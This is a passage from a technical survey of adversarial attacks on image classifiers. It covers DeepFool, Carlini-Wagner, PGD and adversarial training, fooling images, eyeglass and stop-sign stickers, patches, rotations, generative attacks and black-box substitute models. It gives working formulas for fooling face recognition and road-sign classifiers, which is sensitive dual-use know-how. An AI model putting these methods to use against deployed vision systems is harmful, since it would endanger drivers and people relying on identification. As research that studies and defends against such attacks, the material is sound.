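FGSM moves every value by the full budget, so it says little about how small a change would have been enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set out to measure that. If a classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and decides between two labels by the sign of the result, then the boundary between them is flat, and the shortest way across is straight toward it:

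r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

For example, if f(x) = 2 and w = (3, 4), the distance is 2/5 = 0.4 and the change is (−0.24, −0.32), which brings f to zero.

The boundaries between a deep network's labels are curved, so DeepFool approximates them as flat at each step. For every other label, it computes how far the current label's score exceeds that label's score, and the gradient of this difference. Dividing the difference by the gradient's length estimates the distance to that label's boundary. DeepFool moves the picture to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats the calculation from there until the label changes. It enlarges the final change by 2% because the picture can end up exactly on the boundary. The attack is untargeted because it accepts whichever wrong label is nearest.

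On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's average change was 0.19% of the picture's length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM, but DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per picture, ten times as long as FGSM. On a network for CIFAR-10, a set of color pictures 32 pixels square in ten categories, DeepFool found slightly smaller changes than L-BFGS (2.3% against 2.4%) and took about one second instead of more than 50.

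The comparison with FGSM is somewhat unfair, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both methods in L2, but FGSM is designed for L∞. Still, the gap is wide enough to support their warning that a crude attack can make a network look far more robust than it is.

### Carlini and Wagner: an attack that breaks a defense

That warning soon applied to defensive distillation, a defense proposed by Papernot and others that cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The developer trains a network with its raw scores divided by a constant T, often 100, before the softmax, then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce the first one's confidence scores, again dividing by T. The developer removes the division before using the second network.

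Carlini and Wagner found out why attacks failed on defensive distillation. During training, the second network learns to make its raw scores about T times larger to offset the division by T. When that division is removed after training, the softmax receives these much larger scores and returns almost exactly 1 for one label and 0 for the others. The gradient becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The attacks then had no gradient to follow, although there were still misclassified pictures close to the originals.

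Their own attack returns to the smallest-change problem of Szegedy and colleagues and replaces several of its parts. Given a target label t, it solves

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·g(x′)

where g(x′) = max(highest raw score of any other label − raw score of t, −κ)

With κ = 0, g falls to zero as soon as t's score equals the highest score of any other class, and from then on the attack only shrinks the change. With a larger κ, the attack continues until t's score leads by κ. Because g uses the raw scores instead of the softmax output, the gradient does not vanish.

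Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for g. The ordinary training loss, which earlier attacks had used, performed worst, producing changes up to about three times as large as those from the best candidates. Its gradient is tiny near the original picture and then grows very quickly, so no single value of c suits the whole search.

The attack keeps the values between 0 and 1 by writing the picture as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w, which may take any value. The search uses Adam, a fast form of gradient descent, and starts from several random points near the picture so that the result does not depend on one poor local minimum. An outer search looks for the smallest c that still gives the target label. The attack then rounds each value to a whole gray level and repairs any damage the rounding does. Most earlier work had skipped this step because its changes were too large for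 rounding to matter.

Gradient descent handles L0 and L∞ badly, so both need extra steps. For L0, the attack runs the L2 version, finds the changed pixel that contributes least, freezes it at its original value, and repeats until the L2 version can no longer find an adversarial example. For L∞, it penalizes every change above a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks reached the target label every time on ordinary networks. On ImageNet, their L2 attack needed an average change of 0.32 to produce any wrong label, while DeepFool needed 0.91. FGSM reached a randomly chosen target label on ImageNet in only 2% of cases. Their L∞ attack was about as good as Kurakin and others' iterated version of FGSM, which sometimes found slightly smaller changes on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner could also give ImageNet pictures any label they chose by changing only the lowest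 bit of each pixel value.

The attacks also succeeded every time on distilled networks. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average L2 change from 0.33 to 0.60, which is still less than 3 gray levels per value. High-confidence examples made on an undefended network also transferred to the distilled one, so an attacker could avoid its broken gradients.

### Projected gradient descent

The Carlini and Wagner attack took up to a few minutes per picture, which is no obstacle to an attacker but far too slow for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues went back to the budget form of the problem and used projected gradient descent (PGD), which is FGSM in small steps:

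1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the input gradient and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Where a value has moved farther than ε from the original, set it back to the edge of the permitted range.
4. Repeat from the new point.

In symbols, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y)))

where Π is the operation in step 3. Biggio and colleagues had attacked PDF detectors in much the same way in 2013, although without the random start or the sign. The small steps let the attack follow a curved loss, where FGSM commits itself to the slope at the original picture. Mądry and colleagues found that this slope can mislead, since some of the harmful changes they discovered pointed partly against it.

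PGD can still get stuck on a minor peak of the loss. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The peaks lay far apart but had nearly the same height. The paper therefore conjectures that a network that resists PGD should resist any attack that relies on gradients, though a rare higher peak could exist where none of the runs ended.

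They used PGD as the inner part of a two-part training problem:

choose θ to minimize the average of [ the maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ ]

In practice, the training program attacks each picture with PGD and then updates the weights using the attacked picture. If PGD found the exact inner maximum and the resulting loss were very small, no permitted change could fool the network on those pictures. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the training does not guarantee this.

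Training against PGD also requires a large network. A boundary that keeps every permitted version of each picture on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the original pictures. Small networks trained this way assigned every picture the same label, although they could learn the ordinary task.

| Attack on the trained network | MNIST, L∞ budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255 |
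|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss, with PGD | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |

These are accuracies, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Testing only with FGSM would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about ten points. Without adversarial training, the same design labeled 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so adversarial training lowered that figure by about eight points. The defense also gave little protection outside the budget it was trained for. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3.

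### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training remains the basis of the best defenses, and the tests have become more uniform. The usual test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) says it is widely regarded as the most reliable benchmark. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The newest of the 186 dated from 2024, so the leaderboard's records did not change from the start of 2025 into the summer of 2026.

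| Test | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Since 2017, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from under 46% to over 75% when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 gray levels. Such an attacker can still fool the best CIFAR-10 model on about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right. The proportion is similar on ImageNet with a limit of 4 gray levels.

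The last column overstates the loss in accuracy from robustness, because the best ordinary models often have better designs or more training data. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design, and found an average loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

All four records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), a method that adjusts a network after adversarial training. It measures the average and usual spread of each channel's output over the training pictures. It then replaces any output close to the average with the average, on the theory that these small variations matter little to the right answer but an attacker can exploit them. This raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

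These gains call for some caution. Within the band around the average, the adjusted network's output does not respond to small changes, so the gradient through that channel is zero, and vanishing gradients made defensive distillation look strong. AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, which reduces the risk of a misleading result but may not remove it. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that defenses often pass tests with FGSM and PGD but later fail against attacks adapted to those defenses. Two of the networks in that study, which classified voting data, also produced zero gradients, again because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

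The leaderboard also omits at least one better ImageNet result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large transformer on DataComp-1B, a huge collection of pictures from the web. Their model reached 71.0% robust accuracy, 11.4 points above the earlier L∞ record, and 83.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on pictures shrunk to 84 pixels and used attacks of only two or three steps. The result suggests that scale helps a good deal, as Mądry and colleagues expected, and that it can also reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy.

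The ImageNet budget is still 4/255, which *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used to select and test its robust classifiers. Adversarial training protects much less at larger budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255; guessing among the ten categories would give 10%.

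## 2014 to 2019: nonsense images, stickers, rotations and generated images

Adversarial training prepares a network for pictures that differ from ordinary ones by no more than a fixed amount. Attackers don't have to stay within that limit, and from 2014 onward researchers fooled networks with inputs well outside it. They evolved patterns that are meaningless to people, printed stickers and eyeglass frames, rotated ordinary pictures by a few degrees, and used generative models to create pictures from scratch.

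### Images bred from noise

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, did without a starting point. They searched for any image at all that would make a network highly confident in a given label, and called the results "fooling images". Their search imitates evolution and needs only the network's confidence scores, not its gradients:

1. Keep an archive of the best image found so far for each label.
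2. Pick one of these images at random and mutate it.
3. Give the mutated image to the network and read its score for every label.
4. If it beats the current best image for any label, put it in that image's place.

The search used two encodings, which are ways of storing an image so that it can mutate. The direct encoding has one number for each gray pixel and three for each color pixel. The image starts as random noise, and each number mutates independently. The indirect encoding is a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its color. Its units are simple functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so a single mutation can change the whole image. For example, a bell curve applied to the horizontal position makes the image symmetrical from left to right, and a sine wave applied to the vertical position makes it repeat from top to bottom.

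| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Direct (pixel by pixel) | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST digits | Indirect (patterned) | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet photographs | Direct (pixel by pixel) | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet photographs | Indirect (patterned) | 5,000 | 88.11% |

On MNIST, the direct search produced images for every digit at 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. On ImageNet, it reached 99% for only 45 of the 1,000 labels. The patterned images did much better, with a median confidence similar to that for real photographs.

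Directly encoded images look like static to a person. The patterned ones look like abstract designs, and someone who knows the label can often find a hint of it. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many of the designs repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the confidence often fell a little, which suggests that the network responded to local features more than to their arrangement. They had hoped for recognizable pictures, and visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used the indirect encoding to breed recognizable objects by selecting the images they liked.

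Some of the fooling images transferred to another network. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved to fool GoogLeNet, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 possible labels. Even when the scores of three networks were averaged, the search found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 labels.

An obvious defense is to retrain the network with an extra label for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues did this 15 times on MNIST, each time adding the images that had fooled the latest network, and the search still found fooling images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but only when the new label had about seven times as many training images as any other.

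That success may be limited to images made with the indirect encoding. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder images in the new category, so it had evidently learned the encoding's style. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the different results on the two datasets to patterned images being easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. They did not show that the retrained network would resist fooling images made by another method, such as the one they also used of following the input gradient upward from a nearly blank image. That method also gave mostly unrecognizable images at 99.99% confidence.

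Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between labels. The region on the "starfish" side can be far larger than the part that contains starfish, and an image deep inside that region gets a high score however little it resembles a starfish. A model that also estimated how probable the image itself is could discount such scores. Nguyen's team could not test this on ImageNet because no generative model at the time could handle it. In a discouraging related test on digits, a generative model misclassified 97.5% of the images that Goodfellow and colleagues had altered with small perturbations from their fast gradient sign method.

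### Noise without a search

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that evolving the images was unnecessary. They used an older term, "rubbish class", for inputs that a person would assign to none of the available labels. A good classifier should have low confidence in every label for such inputs, so they counted confidence above 50% in any label as an error. They tested 10,000 inputs made of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, without any optimization.

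| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Same network, separate yes-or-no output for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier, MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0% | – |
| Deep network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The linear explanation of small perturbations also applies to these results. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so an input far enough away will get an extreme score for some class. An RBF network's confidence falls with distance from its stored examples, so it has low confidence on noise.

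The MNIST test was somewhat unfair because no camera could produce its images. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, half of the random pixel values are below 0 and about a sixth are above 1. By Goodfellow and colleagues' own argument, the larger magnitude of these values also raises the networks' confidence.

Noise alone does not let the attacker choose the label. Of the MNIST network's errors on noise, 45.3% were "5" and none were "8". To get a chosen label, Goodfellow and colleagues moved the noise one step along the gradient of that label's confidence. On CIFAR-10, attempts succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. An attacker who fails can draw new noise and try again. The researchers concede that a dataset with more labels might still need a longer search.

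They also trained a network to make no errors on plain noise without losing accuracy on real digits. Changing the noise by a single gradient step fooled it again.

### Making a perturbation survive a camera

Fooling images and faint perturbations work most easily when the attacker can send pixel values directly to the network, because a camera adds errors. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured this problem for face recognition. When they could alter every pixel of a face in a digital photograph, an average change of 1.7 gray levels out of 255 succeeded every time. But printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 gray levels per pixel, which would defeat the attack.

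They therefore confined the change to a pair of eyeglass frames, where it could be as strong as necessary. The frames covered about 6.5% of the image. The attacker takes a set of photographs X of the wearer and looks for one pattern r that works on all of them:

minimize [ the sum over all x in X of loss(x + r, target) ] + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r)

The sum makes the pattern tolerate small changes of pose. During the search, the program also moves the frames by up to three pixels and tilts them by up to four degrees. TV (total variation) penalizes sharp differences between neighboring pixels, because cameras record them badly and they look unnatural. For each pixel, NPS (the "non-printability score") multiplies the distances between that pixel's color and 30 colors the printer can produce, so the product is zero when the color matches one of them. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of the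 two penalties.

Sharif and colleagues printed the frames on photo paper for about 22 cents a pair and attached them to real glasses. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of two networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. They avoided recognition, meaning that the network classified them as someone else, in 80% to 100% of photographs. They impersonated a particular person in 16% to 100%. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his photographs, while a woman passed as Colin Powell in only 16.22% of hers. When the system accepted a match only above a confidence threshold, the two weakest of the six impersonations failed completely.

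The conditions favored the attack. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression. One of them needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to avoid recognition by the smaller network. He was the only one of the three who had worn glasses in the training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues suspect the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

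A road sign has to fool a camera at many distances, in changing light. Eykholt and colleagues extended the same approach to the stickers on stop signs described earlier:

minimize λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + [ the average over i of loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), target) ]

Each xᵢ is a view of the sign. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are edited copies with changes to brightness, cropping and shape. Tᵢ turns and resizes the stickers to match the sign in that view. M is a mask, a grid of ones where the stickers go and zeros elsewhere. To place the mask, Eykholt and colleagues first allowed the perturbation anywhere on the sign, with a penalty that favored a few large changes. The changes gathered where the classifier was most sensitive, so they put the stickers there.

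Besides the stop-sign stickers that worked every time in stationary tests, they tried several other objects and a second sign classifier.

| Object and change | Wrong answer sought | Success in stationary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with graffiti lettering | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% |
| Stop sign with stickers, second classifier | Speed Limit 80 | 80% |
| Poster of a right-turn sign with an altered arrow | Stop | 73.33% |
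| Microwave oven with one sticker | Phone | 90% |
| Coffee mug with a sticker | Cash machine | 71.4% |

Each rate in the table comes from only 10 to 15 viewpoints. In video filmed from a moving car, the stickers fooled the second sign classifier in 87.5% of the sampled frames.

People can see all of these changes. Eykholt and colleagues made the stickers look like ordinary vandalism, expecting drivers to notice them without becoming suspicious, but did not test this on drivers.

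These tests also left out the detector, the program that finds the sign in a whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not fool detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method fooled them.

Later tests suggest that both sides were partly right. In 2024, published sticker attacks mostly failed to hide signs from production cars, but in 2026, printed bars on a real speed-limit sign still fooled standard classifiers.

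*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) points out that an attacker who alters signs or glasses has to modify every object separately, and that anyone who inspects the object can see the change. Its own attack instead puts a sticker with a pattern of dots on the camera, where it affects every scene and is hard to notice in the picture.

### A patch for any scene

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a round sticker that was not tied to a particular object. It makes a network classify a picture as "toaster" wherever it appears in the picture. The network classified a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but when they put the sticker beside the banana, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

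The patch p solves

maximize the average of log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))

over many pictures x, locations l and transformations t. A is the operation that scales and rotates the patch as t specifies and pastes it onto x at l. The averaging comes from work by Athalye and others, who had 3D-printed a turtle that networks classified as a rifle from different angles. Because Brown and colleagues also average over pictures, the patch cannot depend on the background. Earlier "universal perturbations" could also fool a network on most pictures, but they changed every pixel.

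An attacker can make an adversarial patch without starting from a particular image or knowing which scene the patch will appear in. The patch can contain any colors, but its area is limited. One attacker could therefore publish a patch for others to print. It resembles the stickers that trigger a backdoor, but it works on a network that nobody has tampered with.

Brown and colleagues trained one patch against five ImageNet networks at once. For a black-box test, they trained a patch on four of the networks and tried it on the fifth. They tested each patch at each size by pasting it at random places on 400 test pictures, and it worked far better than a photograph of a real toaster. The patch had to be quite large to work reliably on an unseen network. A printed patch had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only if it filled a significant part of the picture.

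They also disguised the patch by requiring it to stay close to a tie-dye pattern and cutting it in the shape of a peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness. As in a perturbation attack, there is a starting image and a limit on the distance from it, but both apply to the patch and not to the scene.

Brown and colleagues argue that the patch works because ImageNet classifiers must give one label to a picture that may contain several things. Training therefore teaches the network to pick out the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. If they are right, a detector that labels each item separately should report an extra toaster and still find the banana. They expected this result but did not test it.

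"Adversarial Patch" questioned whether an attack has to be invisible. Many systems run without a person checking each input, and someone who does see the patch may mistake it for art. A defender who prepares only for small changes to an image remains vulnerable to patches.

### Turns and shifts

An image can also look natural after a change that is large in every norm. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall on a black background. Shifting it right by one pixel turns 20 pixels on its left side black and 20 on its right side white. The L0 size of the change is 40, as many pixels as the stroke contains. The L2 size is √40, or about 6.3, and the L∞ size is 1, the largest possible, compared with the usual L∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST. In a photograph with fine texture, a one-pixel shift changes nearly every pixel, yet a person would hardly see it.

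Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) made a more general point in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*: pictures that are close in a norm look alike, but so do some that are far apart. Instead of limiting the norm, they limited rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to about 10% of the picture's width or height, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. A person still sees the same object, slightly crooked or off center. This is still a perturbation attack because it starts from a given picture and changes it within a stated limit.

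The attacker chooses only an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Engstrom and colleagues could therefore try all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, and count the attack on a picture as successful if any of them fooled the network.

| Accuracy of a standard network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
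| One random turn and shift | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Gradient method | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of the whole grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Trying ten random rotations and shifts of a picture fooled the network more often than searching for one with 200 steps of projected gradient descent. As a picture turns and shifts, the loss has many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. With pixel changes, the peaks are about equally high, so it hardly matters which one the search finds. Random tries also require no knowledge of the network beyond its answers.

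Rotating a picture pushes its corners out of the frame, but this lost information does not explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to hold the whole rotated picture and retrained the networks on bordered pictures. Accuracy under the grid attack was still only 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

Training a network to resist small pixel changes did not help much against the grid attack, and on MNIST it lowered accuracy. There, a network trained against L∞ attacks kept 1.20% accuracy under the grid attack, compared with 26.02% for a standard network. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained network kept 6.02% and the standard network 2.80%. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel changes with rotations, the total damage was roughly the sum of the damage from each.

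Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised accuracy under attack to 95.79% on MNIST and 58.90% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.90% on ImageNet. A better method is to generate ten random versions of each training picture and train on the one with the highest loss. Engstrom and colleagues combined this with a vote over several random versions of each test picture, and reached about 98%, 82% and 56% respectively. They expected that a better way to find the worst rotation would raise accuracy further.

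A single random rotation and shift, not chosen by an attacker, lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by over 30 percentage points. A tilted camera could produce the same images, although most people wouldn't call a 30-degree tilt small.

### Pictures from a generator

An attacker who can make a new stop sign has no need to keep it close to an old one. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give this example and argue that any input that fools the classifier without confusing people is a potential threat. In their definition, an unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image x for which

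o(x) ≠ f(x)

where f is the classifier's label and o is the label that people would give. Every successful small perturbation fits this definition, and so does an unaltered photograph that the classifier happens to misread.

Song and colleagues made their images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). One part of a GAN, the generator, turns a list of random numbers called a latent code into a picture. Another part learns to tell these pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to fool it. Song and colleagues used a version that also takes a label, so they could request a picture of a 3, for example. This version has an auxiliary classifier that checks whether the result looks like a 3.

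The attacker leaves the generator alone and searches for a latent code z. To get a picture that people label "source" and the target classifier labels "target", the search minimizes the sum of three terms:

- −log f(target | g(z, source)), which is low when the classifier under attack gives the wrong label.
- λ₁ times the average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), which keeps each number in the code close to that of a random code z⁰.
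- −λ₂·log c(source | g(z, source)), which is low when the auxiliary classifier c gives the intended label.

This search has a starting point and a budget, but both are in the space of codes, where a small step can change the shape of a whole digit. The restriction is meant to keep the results varied, since without it the search might return the same picture every time.

Researchers can assume that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, but a person has to check a generated image. *AT-GAN* (2019) notes that the auxiliary classifier's agreement does not guarantee that an image looks realistic to people. Song and colleagues had five paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label each image or mark it as not legitimate, then took the majority vote. This procedure gave the correct label for 99.6% of real MNIST digits.

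The first targets were two certified defenses. Such a defense comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given picture, no change within a budget can alter the network's answer. For an L∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST, the proofs guaranteed that perturbation attacks would succeed at most 35.0% of the time against one defense and 5.8% against the other. The generated digits succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time. These results don't contradict the proofs, which cover only changes within the budget to a given picture.

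Networks with adversarial training did no better against generated images. On MNIST, these images fooled a network by Mądry and colleagues in 85.2% of cases, compared with 10.4% for the best published perturbation attack. When the task was to classify photographs of faces by gender, generated images succeeded in 91.1% of cases, compared with 20.5% for projected gradient descent.

In the test of certified defenses, Song and colleagues kept only pictures that the classifier got wrong, so the success rate is the percentage of those pictures that people labeled as intended. It depends heavily on the quality of the generator and does not measure how hard the search was. The lowest rates, 48.3% and 57.3%, were for the digit 1.

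Workers who saw a generated digit next to a real one could also often tell which was generated. They were right 76.8% of the time for the first defense and 78.2% for the second, where guessing would give 50%. Perturbation attacks strong enough to succeed about as often were easier to spot, at 92.9% and 87.6%.

The pictures made to fool the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues transferred only modestly to an ordinary network of the same design, cutting its accuracy from 99.5% to 95.1%. Adding a little optimized noise to the pictures lowered it to 78.3%.

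Researchers soon used generators to design physical objects as well. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) trained one to design eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition more robustly than earlier frames and attracted less notice. Text-to-image models have since largely replaced GANs. Most are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that fits a written description. The 2025 attack described earlier used a text-to-image model to design false signs that registered on the dashboards of two production cars. This was a more demanding test than a vote on digits, because the pictures still had to work after being printed, captured by a camera and processed by the car's software.

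### How much of image space a label fills

Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a label's region is much larger than the set of pictures that belong in it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured these regions and concluded that their size is the basic cause of adversarial examples.

For each label, they consider all possible images to which a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's "perceptual manifold". To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient upward until the confidence passes 90%. They then estimate the number of dimensions along which the samples vary, using the participation ratio

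(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction and D is the number of values in an image. If the samples varied equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio would be 20.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the region for each label had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real pictures with that label had about 10 by the same measure and about 20 by another. On ImageNet, the network's regions had over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while photographs had about 20. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, gave similar results, even when the text was a string of random letters.

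Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with nearly as many dimensions as the whole space passes close to every point in it. In a simplified model where the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid, the missing dimensions contribute

(D − d)/6

to the average squared distance from a random image. That is about 509 for 20 dimensions and 2 for 3,060. Another term accounts for points that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge, and in their simulation the total falls from about 500 to about 50. Even 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, four times the most that the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 permits, so the model gets the direction of the effect right but not its size.

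They also compared 18 real networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, and random images lay farther from those regions. The most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions per label. For a few labels with the fewest dimensions, the samples began to look like a horse, dog or deer instead of noise.

The account explains both fooling images and small perturbations. The noise samples are fooling images, made much as Nguyen and colleagues made theirs with gradients. They exist because the region extends far beyond real pictures, and small perturbations exist because it also comes close to pictures of everything else.

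The evidence for causation is weaker than the evidence for correlation. The search starts from noise that already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a short step is enough to reach 90% confidence, the samples keep nearly all of that variation. The dimension count may therefore partly reflect the fact that short steps work, rather than independently explain it. A stronger test would reduce the dimensions directly during training and measure whether robustness increased.

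The argument also has little bearing on rotations and shifts, which do not take the shortest path to a wrong label. Adversarial training seems to shrink the regions, but Engstrom and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network did worse than an ordinary one when an attacker could both rotate and shift the digits.

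## 2015 to 2019: the terms for what the attacker knows and wants

By 2015, researchers had fooled deep networks with invisible changes and with meaningless patterns, but they had no common way to describe an attacker's goal or the knowledge an attack required. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) charted attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge. A later guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), treats assumptions about the attacker as part of the defense itself. Without them, the claim that a defense works is either impossible or trivial to refute by experiment.

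### Four goals and five levels of knowledge

The 2015 chart lists four goals:

- Confidence reduction makes the network less sure of its answer.
- Misclassification gets any wrong label.
- Targeted misclassification produces an input, of whatever kind, that gets a chosen label.
- Source/target misclassification gives a particular existing input a chosen label.

Papernot and colleagues classed the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues as targeted misclassification. They used "source/target misclassification" for the photographs that Szegedy and colleagues altered so that a network labeled them "ostrich".

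The knowledge axis runs from the strongest attacker to the weakest:

| Level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Training data and network | Everything, including the weights |
| Network | The design and the weights, but not the training data |
| Training data | Data from the same source, but not the network |
| Oracle | The network's answers to inputs of the attacker's choice |
| Samples | A fixed collection of inputs and answers |

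An attacker with an oracle can change an input slightly and see whether the answer changes. An attacker with only samples can't run this test and would probably need a great many samples. Cryptographers make the same distinction between codebreakers who can choose which messages to encrypt and those who can only collect encrypted messages along with the originals.

Most later papers use three levels of attacker knowledge. Biggio and Roli define them by four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, and has to collect other data. A black-box attacker supposedly knows none of them, but Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with zero knowledge, because the attacker has to know what the model is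 for and which changes could affect it. For example, an attacker who adds unused code to a malicious program won't fool a detector that watches what programs do when they run.

### Gradients and substitute models

In the white-box attack that Papernot and colleagues presented with their chart, the attacker calculates how raising each pixel would change the network's output F for every label, and gives pixel i the score

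(∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all other labels j|

where t is the label the attacker wants. The score is zero if raising the pixel would lower the output for t or raise the total for the other labels. The attacker changes the pixels with the highest scores, recalculates and repeats. On MNIST digits, this produced the chosen label 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

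An attacker without the weights can train a second network, called a substitute, and use its gradients. The attack then depends on transfer. Biggio and colleagues had done this in 2013 with 100 PDF files labeled by the classifier under attack. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues published a version for deep networks that requires very little real data:

1. Collect a few suitable inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
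2. Choose a network design that suits the task.
3. Submit the inputs to the target model and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on these labels.
5. Make a new input from each existing one, add it to the collection, and return to step 3.

Each new input is

x + λ·sign(∇ₓ F(x))

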